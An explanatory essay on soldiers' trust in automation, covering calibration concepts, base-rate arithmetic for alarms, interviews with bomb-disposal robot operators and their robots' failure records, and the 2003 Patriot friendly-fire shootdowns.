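# Soldiers' trust in robots, drones and automated weapons: the field evidence

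## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured in the field

Trust in automation is a topic in human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. In armed forces, it concerns how far soldiers (here including sailors, marines and aircrew) depend on bomb-disposal robots, drones, automated air defences and software that recommends targets, and whether the machines are reliable enough to justify it. Crews who depend too much on a missile battery can shoot down their own side's aircraft, as Patriot crews did in 2003. Depending too little on a machine can lead crews to ignore a correct warning, or to send a person to do a job that a robot would have done more safely.

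Researchers define trust as an attitude, namely a person's willingness to depend on a machine when something is at stake. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the machine's output, checking it or overriding it. Researchers learn about trust by asking people and about reliance by watching them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that military laboratories still cite, separates the two because other factors also affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. A person may also distrust a system but have to use it anyway, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out.

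People's stated trust in automation can differ widely from how much they use it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) put 17 active-duty military aviators through four simulator sessions in which they had to handle several flying tasks at once. Automation was available for four of the tasks and worked either 70% or 90% of the time. The aviators filled in one questionnaire about their general readiness to trust technology and another about their trust in this system. Neither predicted how much they used the automation. Workload was a better predictor, as aviators under a heavier load were more likely to follow the automation's prompts. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use, but its result is still a reason to be cautious about inferring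 behaviour from a questionnaire.

### Where the idea of calibration comes from

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator stops monitoring or decides badly. Disuse is neglecting it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without considering the effect on the people left in it. Lee and See then linked misuse and disuse to trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds this and leads to misuse, while undertrust, which they called distrust, falls short of it and leads to disuse.

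They also saw that a single level of trust in "the system" is too crude. Trust has good resolution when it changes in proportion to the machine's capability. It has specificity when it reflects how well a particular function works at a particular time. A radar crew might have every reason to trust the tracking of an aircraft but much less reason to trust the computer's label for it, and less still when the sky is crowded. Calibrated trust therefore means trust that fits the machine's performance in the situation at hand.

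Automation bias and algorithm aversion are errors in what people do. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or failing to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission), as *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines them. The cruise ship Royal Majesty, one of Lee and See's examples, ran aground after an error of omission. Its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew stepping in. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right, or more reliable than one's own judgment. The same person can show both, deferring to the machine in a hard case and overruling it in an easy one.

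How an error in trust appears also depends on the person's role in the decision. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, uses the common division between a human in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve before the machine acts, while a person on the loop watches a machine that acts unless somebody stops it. Someone in the loop who overtrusts the machine gives an approval, which leaves a record. On the loop, overtrust means doing nothing, and a log cannot show whether the crew considered the machine's choice and agreed or had stopped paying attention.

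### Advice taken and advice refused

A piece of advice is right or wrong, and the person follows it or does not, so there are four possible results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested cadets at West Point, names them as follows.

| | The machine was right | The machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed the advice | Correct use | Automation bias |
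| The person rejected the advice | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Armies and contractors can easily count how often operators agree with a system, but this count adds together the two cells in the top row of the table, correct recommendations that were accepted and wrong ones that were accepted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a targeting aid makes 100 recommendations and an officer accepts 90. If the aid was right 90 times and the officer refused only the ten bad recommendations, the officer made no mistakes. If the aid was right only 50 times, the officer accepted at least 40 bad recommendations. Agreement is 90% in both cases. Knowing the aid's overall accuracy is still not enough to judge the officer's decisions, because with an aid that is right 90 times, a second officer could also reach 90% agreement by accepting all ten bad recommendations and refusing ten good ones.

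*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing with real people, though the task was pricing used cars. The 240 participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw the separate assessments behind it, one based on photographs and one on specifications, along with written explanations. The group that saw more information agreed with the AI more often (74% of cases against 65%) and made more correct decisions (67% against 62%), but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes (about 35% against 44%). Agreeing more often improved its results because the AI was usually right. Following the AI every time would have produced 75% correct decisions, more than any group achieved. Missing more of the AI's mistakes in exchange for more correct decisions overall may be acceptable when pricing used cars,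 but with a weapon it depends on how much harm those mistakes would do.

If a gunner already thought an aircraft was hostile before the computer labelled it hostile, firing doesn't show that the gunner relied on the computer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes cases in which the person's first judgment already matched the advice. Laboratory researchers deal with the problem by asking for a decision both before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did, but nobody records a crew's first judgment in combat.

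### Why a very good detector can be wrong half the time

How much an alarm deserves to be believed depends on the detector and also on how many real threats are about. All the figures in this example are invented. An air-defence system detects 99% of missiles and mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. On one day it tracks 2 missiles and 2,000 friendly aircraft. On average the day produces:

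| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 missiles | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 friendly aircraft | 2 | 1,998 |

Out of 3.98 alarms, 2 are false, or about half, even though the system labelled 99.9% of all tracks correctly. The absence of an alarm deserves more trust than an alarm does, since a track without one is almost certainly friendly.

In general, if the system detects a share *h* of *m* missiles and mislabels a share *f* of *n* friendly aircraft, the probability that an alarm is true is

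p = hm / (hm + fn).

Changing only the traffic greatly changes the share of alarms that are true. With 20 missiles in the same sky, 91% of alarms are true. With none, as in peacetime, every alarm is false, and a crew that hears two a day will learn to ignore them. On the first day of a war, the same crew would undertrust the alarms, which would be much more likely to be true although the software had not changed. A crew trained on simulated raids full of missiles would probably overtrust them.

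Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that when the danger is rare, even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds give mostly false warnings, and that operators then often respond slowly or not at all. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same point about warning systems in cars. Parasuraman and Riley thought false alarms were a common cause of disuse, and blamed designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the event is.

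Half the alarms being false does not mean that the crew should hold fire. Let *M* be the harm that firing would prevent if the track is a missile, reduced to allow for the chance that the interceptor misses. Let *F* be the harm that firing would do if the track is friendly. Firing is worth it when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose an air-defense crew is tracking either a missile that would kill 20 people in a barracks or a friendly jet with two people aboard. The crew should fire if the probability that it is a missile exceeds 2/22, or 9%, so an alarm with an even chance of being true is enough. If the friendly aircraft might be a transport with 100 people aboard, the threshold rises to 83% and the crew should hold fire.

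Alternatively, the crew should check, if there is time. Suppose that a second, independent sensor flags 95% of missiles and 10% of friendly aircraft. When both sensors flag the same track, the probability of a missile rises from about 50% to about 90%, which is enough even in the case of the transport. This calculation holds only if the second sensor is independent of the first. In the used-car experiment, the photo-based and specification-based assessments came from the same model, and their agreement carried no information about whether the advice was right. Participants still took it as confirmation. When Mishra and colleagues displayed the agreement, participants caught 25% of the AI's errors in those cases, down from 37.5%. A crew could make the same mistake with two screens fed by one radar.

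A decision can be sound under this rule, given what the crew knew, and still count as "automation bias" in the four-outcome table. This happens if a crew fires at a 50% alarm to save the barracks and hits a friendly jet. Strong evidence of overtrust would require a pattern of firing below the threshold, because a single result like this one proves little.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a more basic objection. Calibration assumes that the choice is fixed and well defined, and that somebody can establish the right answer. They accept the idea for such problems but argue that researchers have applied it far beyond them. Air defence mostly meets these conditions, since a track is or is not a missile and people usually find out which. Software that recommends people or buildings to strike meets them less well, because whether a man was a combatant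 can remain in dispute permanently, and the software's advice doesn't settle whether striking was the right choice at all.

### Five kinds of evidence

To place a real decision in the table, an investigator needs to know what the machine advised, what the soldier did and what the target really was. The available kinds of evidence vary widely in how much of this information they include.

| | Machine's advice | Soldier's choice | Truth about the target | Real danger |
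|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | As remembered | As remembered | Seldom | Often |
| Official inquiries | Often, from logs | From logs and testimony | Usually | Yes |
| Surveys | No | No, attitudes only | No | Varies |
| Field trials | Yes | Observed | Yes | Little |
| Experiments | Yes, set in advance | Recorded | Yes | No |

Researchers can interview people who used the machine when their lives depended on it, and can learn reasons that logs don't record, such as why a crew stopped using a feature. But interviews are self-reports, and although the aviators in the simulator could describe their trust well, their descriptions did not predict what they did. Soldiers who talk to researchers may also have a reputation or a unit to protect.

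An official inquiry has far better material on a single event, but governments hold inquiries when an airliner or a friendly jet goes down, not when a crew correctly ignores a false alarm. Inquiries therefore record cases where crews followed wrong advice, and sometimes cases where they rejected right advice. They record almost no cases where crews followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, so nobody can work out a rate from them. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a crew's misjudgment of an alarm with a 50% chance of being right look like an obvious mistake.

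Surveys can cover more people, but they are useful only if their questions measure trust. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few American military research programmes on AI or autonomy studied trust directly, and called for experiments under operational conditions. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust. As part of that effort, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data for *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. They wrote their own questionnaire, in which they asked soldiers, among other things, whether they would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy". The questions did not group together statistically as questions about trust should, so the researchers concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly.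 Some questions had also asked two things at once.

Researchers can use physical measures, such as brain recordings or analysis of facial expressions, instead of asking soldiers about their trust. Ranes and colleagues left these measures out because they track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. Soldiers in combat have many reasons for stress besides distrust of a machine.

Field trials use real soldiers and real hardware, but the hardware is often a prototype. In the live-fire event that Mezzacappa and colleagues describe, the drone exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it were able to zero the weapon and finish a round of practice. Those soldiers may well have judged the machine in front of them fairly, but their opinion is a poor guide to how far soldiers should trust the version an army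 eventually buys. A polished demonstration model would also mislead, by leading soldiers to expect too much of the final version.

Only experiments reliably fill all four cells, because the researcher decides when the advice will be wrong and can record the participant's first judgment before giving it. But they are less realistic. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI. Experiments with cadets and officers have more relevant participants, but wrong answers on a screen still have no deadly consequences.

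Secrecy affects every kind of evidence. Some of the 114 soldiers held their group discussions in a classified space, and the researchers had to screen the transcripts. More seriously, armed forces seldom publish how often a system misses or raises a false alarm in the field, and those are the *h* and *f* of the formula. Without them, an outsider can establish that a crew followed wrong advice, but not whether following it was a poor decision at the time.

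## Bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan

American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan used small tracked robots to inspect homemade bombs and pull them apart or blow them up from a distance. The standard models were iRobot's PackBot and Foster-Miller's TALON. The TALON weighed about 100 pounds, according to Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced*, and teams usually destroyed a mine or unexploded shell by using the robot's arm to place plastic explosive on it. If the explosion came early, it damaged the robot instead of hurting the team.

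The robots quickly became common. *An Analysis of the First Fifteen Years of the Department of Defense* (McMillan and McPhee, 2014) cites about 20,000 TALON missions by the end of 2004. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *NDIA Briefing* (2007) lists 162 ground robots of all kinds in 2004 and more than 5,000 in 2007.

A soldier drove each robot by remote control, watching video from its cameras. The PackBot could fold itself into a few preset postures, but the operator decided where it went and what it touched. Colonel Bedell noted in *Small Ground Robots Effectiveness and Acquisition Strategy* that each robot needed its own operator, who lost track of the surroundings while driving. Another soldier had to stand guard unless the operator was far enough away to be safe.

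The robot gave the operator no advice to accept or refuse, so automation bias hardly applies. Trusting the robot meant relying on its radio link, cameras and arm to keep working until the job was done. An operator who trusted it too much could end up with a robot stuck beside a live bomb, while distrust could lead to a person being sent there unnecessarily.

### When a robot failed

If the robot broke down, the team could repair it, send another, or send a technician in a heavy protective suit. Bomb technicians call the technician's approach to the bomb "the long walk", and Brian Castner, who commanded a bomb-disposal unit in Iraq, used the phrase as the title of his 2012 memoir. The technician also risked being shot, because insurgents sometimes planted a bomb to draw the team into a sniper's range.

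Some robot failures forced a team member to walk out even when the bomb could have waited. An Army team leader told the researcher Julie Carpenter that a robot might lose its connection, get stuck or tangle itself in the tubing used to set off a charge, and then somebody had to fetch it. Teams improvised repairs, such as duct-taping a tool to the robot's claw. Another interviewee had sent two robots out together several times.

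The military also set up repair shops in Iraq. The U.S. Army's *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives* describes one that aimed to finish repairs within four hours, so that units would not have to risk lives working without a robot. The shop's manager said everyone left with a working robot, though not always the one they had brought in.

### What 23 operators told Carpenter

For her doctoral thesis, *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 current or former US bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. She advertised on Facebook and LinkedIn, emailed ordnance companies and put up flyers near bases, offering $35 for an hour, but asking participants to suggest others worked best. The 22 men and one woman had served an average of 13 years, and 15 of the 23 were from the Army.

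Carpenter met nine of them in coffee shops and spoke to the other 14 over Skype. Each completed a questionnaire and then talked with her for about 40 minutes, guided by 12 prepared questions, such as how they felt about the robot they had worked with longest. Carpenter and a colleague coded the transcripts separately, and two serving bomb technicians checked the findings. None of the prepared questions was about trust or whether anyone had ever held a robot back to protect it. Those subjects came up in conversation or in follow-up questions.

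On the questionnaire, all 23 defined a robot as a tool, device or machine. Many then described their own robots differently. One called his an extension of his hands. Another said he could tell who was driving a robot from how it moved. "Brady" (participants' names are Carpenter's pseudonyms) had a TALON called Elly and coaxed it aloud while pulling bombs apart. "Connor" and his two teammates slept in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the aisle, and the youngest named it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle.

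Not everyone named their robots. "Jed", a Navy team leader, said that a younger, larger team of his had done so, but an older one never got round to it. Carpenter found that people were more likely to name a robot if they had worked with it for a long time, and that they usually did so as a joke.

Their reactions to losing a robot were mixed too. "Ben" described a sense of loss, though much weaker than he would feel if a friend were wounded. After a bomb destroyed his friend's robot, somebody put up a sign, written as if by the robot, asking the friend why he had killed it. Jed was angry at losing equipment and a little melancholy, saying "Poor little fella," but he was mostly glad that the bomb had hit the robot instead of his team.

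### Did attachment change any mission?

Carpenter asked Brady whether danger to the robot had ever affected his decisions. He answered "yes and no". He said he would always rather lose a robot than a person, and he wouldn't miss any particular robot much, because the team had spares. But each robot had its own quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and he didn't want to learn another after four months with one. This practical reason for sparing a robot would apply equally to a rifle or a truck. In Carpenter's summary, operators reported that the risk of losing the robot did not affect their decisions.

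Press coverage gave a different impression. Armstrong's news release for Carpenter's university, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, reported the operators' denials in the text but put the possibility in the headline. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) then presented that possibility as Carpenter's conclusion. Carpenter was partly responsible, because she had told Armstrong, "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making", a claim that goes well beyond her findings.

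An earlier, unsigned article, StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), reported that troops gave robots covering fire and would not send them on suicide missions "unless it's really important". The passage names no unit or incident. If the report is accurate, soldiers would still have had a practical reason to protect the robots, which were scarce and kept them away from bombs.

Carpenter reports no case in which a team had a working robot available but sent a person or did nothing because they didn't want to lose it. Showing that attachment changed a mission would require such a case. Her study can't rule one out, because she couldn't watch anyone at work, and people who take pride in setting their feelings aside under pressure are unlikely to admit that they risked a teammate for a machine. Participants also recommended their friends for the study, which may have given her a group with similar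 views. I read the study as good evidence that some operators grew fond of their robots, but as almost no evidence either way about how that affected missions.

### Attachment and trust

Attachment to a robot, meaning reluctance to lose it, is separate from trust in it. An operator can be fond of a robot that barely works. Attachment may also make an operator want to keep a robot in the truck, even when they trust it enough to send it out.

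Several of Carpenter's interviewees had little trust in their robots. "Aaron", an Army sergeant, said that if his team felt anything towards the robot it was "anger and frustration", because it kept losing its radio link and sometimes spun in circles for no reason he could find. "Mino", from the Air Force, had little confidence in a robot that swerved into walls or whose batteries died. "Sarah" described losing the picture for two or three seconds and no longer knowing which way the robot was facing.

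Yet the interviewees agreed that a team should send a robot instead of a person whenever it could. They relied heavily on the robots even though they often had little trust in them, which makes sense when the alternative is for a person to approach the bomb.

### How often the robots broke down

The best failure figures from the period support the operators' complaints. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies covering 15 models of ground robot in military or search-and-rescue use. One study followed 13 robots over two years, another covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, and the other eight were field tests at an Army base. On average, a robot ran for 6 to 20 hours before something failed. In one 1997 test, testers recorded 35 failures in 32 days.

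The arm and other moving parts accounted for half the failures in one study, and the control system for 54% in another. Carlson and Murphy also listed short radio range and too little bandwidth for video among the common problems. Sarah and Aaron described similar problems.

Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, found that the average depended on what counted as a failure. Crews could repair about two-thirds of the failures on the spot, but in one study 94% of failures stopped the job until someone made the repair. She also found that human errors were more often slips, where the operator meant to do the right thing but pressed the wrong control, than mistakes in the plan.

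A rough calculation shows what these averages meant for a team. If failures come at a constant rate, a robot that averages *T* hours between them will get through a job of *t* hours with probability

p = e^(−t/T).

If breakdowns occur at a constant average rate, a robot that averages 6 hours between breakdowns has about an 85% chance of finishing a one-hour job without one, and a robot that averages 20 hours has about a 95% chance. If a team always sent the robot first and sent a person only when it broke down, even the less reliable robot would spare the team about 85 of every 100 walks to a bomb, leaving aside bombs that no robot could handle. An operator could therefore have a low opinion of that robot and still be right to send it first every time.

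If a second robot were in reserve and the two failed independently, both would fail on only about 2% of jobs. But a wall that blocks one robot's radio will probably block the other's.

Over 100 one-hour jobs, the operator would see between 5 and 17 breakdowns. Most would be obvious immediately from the screen or a dead control, and many would only cause delays. These are good conditions for learning what a machine can do. The team leader Carpenter calls "Jeremy" had a fairly exact opinion of what different models could do. He thought one older model was good for work in the United States but too slow and bulky for Iraq, and that its replacements did the minimum needed for most incidents there.

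But operators learned very little from some breakdowns. Aaron never found out why his robot spun, so he couldn't predict when it would happen again. Undertrust was harder to correct than overtrust, because a team that left its robot in the truck would not discover that the robot could have done the job. When a repair shop handed back a different machine, the operator could no longer use what he had learned about the old one's quirks.

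Training could have filled some of these gaps. Bedell found that the Army had bought most of its robots through an urgent process, without training manuals, and that many units first used them at a training centre or after arriving in the war zone. Carpenter's interviewees also said they had little hands-on practice with robots at bomb-disposal school.

In *Robot mechanics stay busy as machines take a beating* (Stars and Stripes, 2008), a repairman in Germany said soldiers should push robots to their limits in training, for example to find out whether one could climb over a bank of earth. He attributed about 20% of the damage in the war zones to battle and blamed operators for the rest. That split leaves out ordinary wear, which a report from DVIDS, the military's news service, says includes worn tracks and damaged cameras and motors. Still, StrategyPage reported that the most common damage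 was an arm broken by lifting more than its limit, usually under ten pounds. An operator who does that without knowing the limit has trusted the arm too much.

This evidence doesn't show whether the 23 operators' trust matched how reliable their robots were. The failure data come mostly from other robots used elsewhere, and nobody compared an interviewee's opinion with the record of the robot he or she drove.

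### The armed robots

In 2007 the US Army sent three armed TALON robots, known as SWORDS, to Iraq. Each carried a light machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. Arming the first one had taken six months and about $2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*.

The three robots never went on patrol. Robert Quinn, a vice president at Foster-Miller, which made them, said in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that senior Army leaders were not comfortable sending the robots on combat missions, for safety reasons, and that the robots were in fixed positions behind sandbags. Quinn had little to gain by inventing a restriction that made his company's product look less useful. *Gun-toting robots* also reports that users had orders to keep the robots in place, partly because of "involuntary movements".

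A more dramatic version spread in April 2008, after Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground-force programmes, spoke at a robotics conference. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the robots had apparently tried to aim at their own side, but it quoted Fahey as saying only that the gun "started moving when it was not intended to move". *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded* (2008) corrected another claim, that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq, and included Fahey's confirmation that they had never fired when they weren't supposed to.

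Commanders could reasonably have kept armed robots behind sandbags even if they rarely failed, while sending equally unreliable bomb-disposal robots out every day. When a bomb-disposal robot spins in circles, the team usually loses time, but a machine gun that swings round by itself could kill the soldiers beside it.

The Army had not yet settled its rules for armed ground robots when Bedell wrote, around 2010, well before the later US trials of armed robotic vehicles and the use of ground robots in Ukraine. Because SWORDS was kept in fixed positions, soldiers also couldn't learn how it behaved on patrol, whereas bomb-disposal teams had learned their robots' faults by driving them to thousands of bombs.

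## Patriot missile crews and the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, entered service in the early 1980s. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van operated by two soldiers. Several batteries answer to a battalion command centre. Patriot's computer labels each object on the radar as, for instance, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. Unlike operators of the bomb-disposal robots, Patriot crews have to decide whether to accept the machine's judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two allied jets appeared to crews as missiles. Patriot batteries shot both down, killing three aircrew.

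### A firing mode borrowed from nuclear defence

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, so the crew is "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew is "on the loop". In both modes, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he wrote that an engineer at the main contractor had told him the company adapted the automatic mode's firing logic from Safeguard, an American system that briefly defended against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's operators gave the go-ahead, the computer controlled the battle at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Commanders in a nuclear war would also have accepted risks that they would never take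 in a smaller war.

Patriot operates at lower altitudes than Safeguard did, in the same airspace as friendly aircraft. Those aircraft made thousands of flights in Iraq, so even a computer as accurate as Safeguard's would have raised far more false alarms. Hawley also called Patriot's logic "brittle" because it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. The automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing and gave operators few chances to influence what it did.

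When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each engagement by hand. Experts have disputed how many Iraqi Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army was delighted with its performance. There were also stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. In Hawley's view, the Army's pride led to complacency, and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode.

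### The Tornado, 22 March

Two British Tornado bombers were returning to their base in Kuwait on the third night of the war when a Patriot missile shot down the second one. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, and the landing jet met them. The crew's screen showed the symbol of a missile flying straight at them.

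The Patriot crew queried the track by IFF and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that its crew did not know because some such failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, but a transponder without power would presumably not have answered in that mode either. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

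If the crew had held fire, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gave them less than 10 seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.) The two estimates may count from different moments. The British figure seems more reliable, because the inquiry had the crew's witness statements and Hawley mentioned his figure only in passing. The difference matters because in a minute an operator could at least have checked how the track was moving.

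In April 2003 a spokesperson for US Central Command, which ran the war, listed the weapons Iraq had fired. The list, printed in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, includes ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missiles. If the list is complete, every alarm for an anti-radiation missile in the war was false. The two soldiers in the van couldn't have known that, but the people who set the criteria knew roughly what weapons Iraq owned, and the British inquiry thought they should have made the criteria much tighter.

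The Tornado shootdown counts as automation bias, but it is harder to say that the crew decided badly. They had a missile symbol, no IFF reply and no wider air picture, and they believed the missile was coming for them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Most of the people who misplaced their trust in this case were far from the van.

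### The F-16, 25 March

Three days later, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar after the radar had targeted the jet, FlightGlobal reported. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Nobody was hurt.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, quotes a pilot's reaction. The pilot thanked God that there were no casualties, but complained that Patriots had regularly been locking on to friendly jets and noted that there was now one fewer radar to do it. Aircrew had no say in how a battery classified them, and this pilot, at least, had stopped assuming that Patriot could tell friend from enemy. The incident doesn't show whether the battery's operators trusted their screens, because they did not fire.

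### The F/A-18, 2 April

The second shootdown had a longer history. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported on it for a Dallas television station after living with the Patriot battalion involved. In Kuwait before the invasion, his team saw symbols for nonexistent ballistic missiles appear on the screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's maker, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told the team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but nobody passed on its experience to the units in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews couldn't practise recognising them.

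After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews switch the launchers to standby, so the system could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery identified one of them as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the same jet and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery. According to the official summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), this made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

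They were wrong to take this as confirmation. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. Ding follows the physicist Theodore Postol, who proposed that Patriot radars working close together and following one aircraft can create a "ghost" missile between them. On either account, agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed. As with the two screens fed by one radar, the readings were not independent, though here they appeared to be.

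The tactical director at the command centre then ordered the launchers brought to ready. According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which the director had either forgotten or never known, and only the standby setting had kept them from firing. The first launcher to reach ready fired an interceptor, which switched on its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile that wasn't there, and found the F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Riggs was told that the screen in the van showed a missile destroyed and that the crew were euphoric.

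The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch, which would make it a deliberate decision. Hawley's version is more convincing because his team had read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the case, and Riggs's sources gave much the same sequence. But those sources were anonymous, and Riggs had left the battery before that night. The battalion's electronic data recorders weren't working, so the investigators had little to check anyone's memory against.

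If Hawley is right, overtrust explains only part of what happened. The operators believed the label, and nobody opened the display tab that would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. But the director seems to have been trying to keep a human decision in the process, and failed because they lost track of which mode the system was in. The commanders' safeguard made that mistake easy, because the same order that prepared a launcher also released it to fire.

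An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was based on hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### From overtrust to disuse

A battery about 100 miles to the south saw the classification of the other F/A-18 flying with White that night change from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile, and was directly ordered to launch. Its officers held fire while they examined the flight data, and the jet flew on. Riggs notes that they had more time than the crew at the front, but they had the same equipment.

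The next day, the screen of the battery that had killed White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to fire, but its officers did nothing because they did not trust the system. If the tracks were friendly aircraft, as Riggs's sources believed, the officers were right to hold fire. But they had done so by disregarding the system, and they had no way to pick out a real missile among the 15.

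The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, went further and took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery now needed specific permission for each shot, and there is often no time to get it when a ballistic missile is incoming. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from the war. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the US military had gone from misuse to disuse of the system in under two weeks, although its radars and software had not changed.

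The ban may still have been sensible. No Patriot fired again in that war, and the ban did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley calls luck. The Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot when he wrote in 2017.

### Two wrong engagements in eleven

Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in 2003, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which gives an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board also counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles, and judged eight to be successes and one a probable success. Central Command gave Arms Control Today the same count, and added that Patriot units had not fired at another six missiles because of where they were going to land.

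Ding gives a higher figure of three engagements in 12, or 25%. His third case is the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft fired and the battery didn't, so 2 in 11 is the better measure of wrong firings. The total of 11 is uncertain because Hawley's nine are for American units only, whereas the Defense Science Board was describing a force that included 22 allied fire units. The Board also heard a briefing titled "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests more than 11 firings, though crews may have fired several times at one target.

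The bigger difficulty is interpreting the 18%. With only 11 cases, the long-run share of wrong engagements could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The figure also covers only firings, so it leaves out the false tracks that crews looked at and ignored. Riggs wrote that there were hundreds of these. If that is even roughly right, crews refused wrong advice far more often than they followed it. Nobody has published how many false tracks each battery saw, how close it came to firing, or how often somebody like the Raytheon employee had to step in.

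The small number of errors is less surprising, and less reassuring, given the volume of air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the month, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. With some 60 fire units watching, the Defense Science Board estimated that a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a one-in-a-million fault could therefore kill somebody. The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to this war.

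### What Hawley's team found

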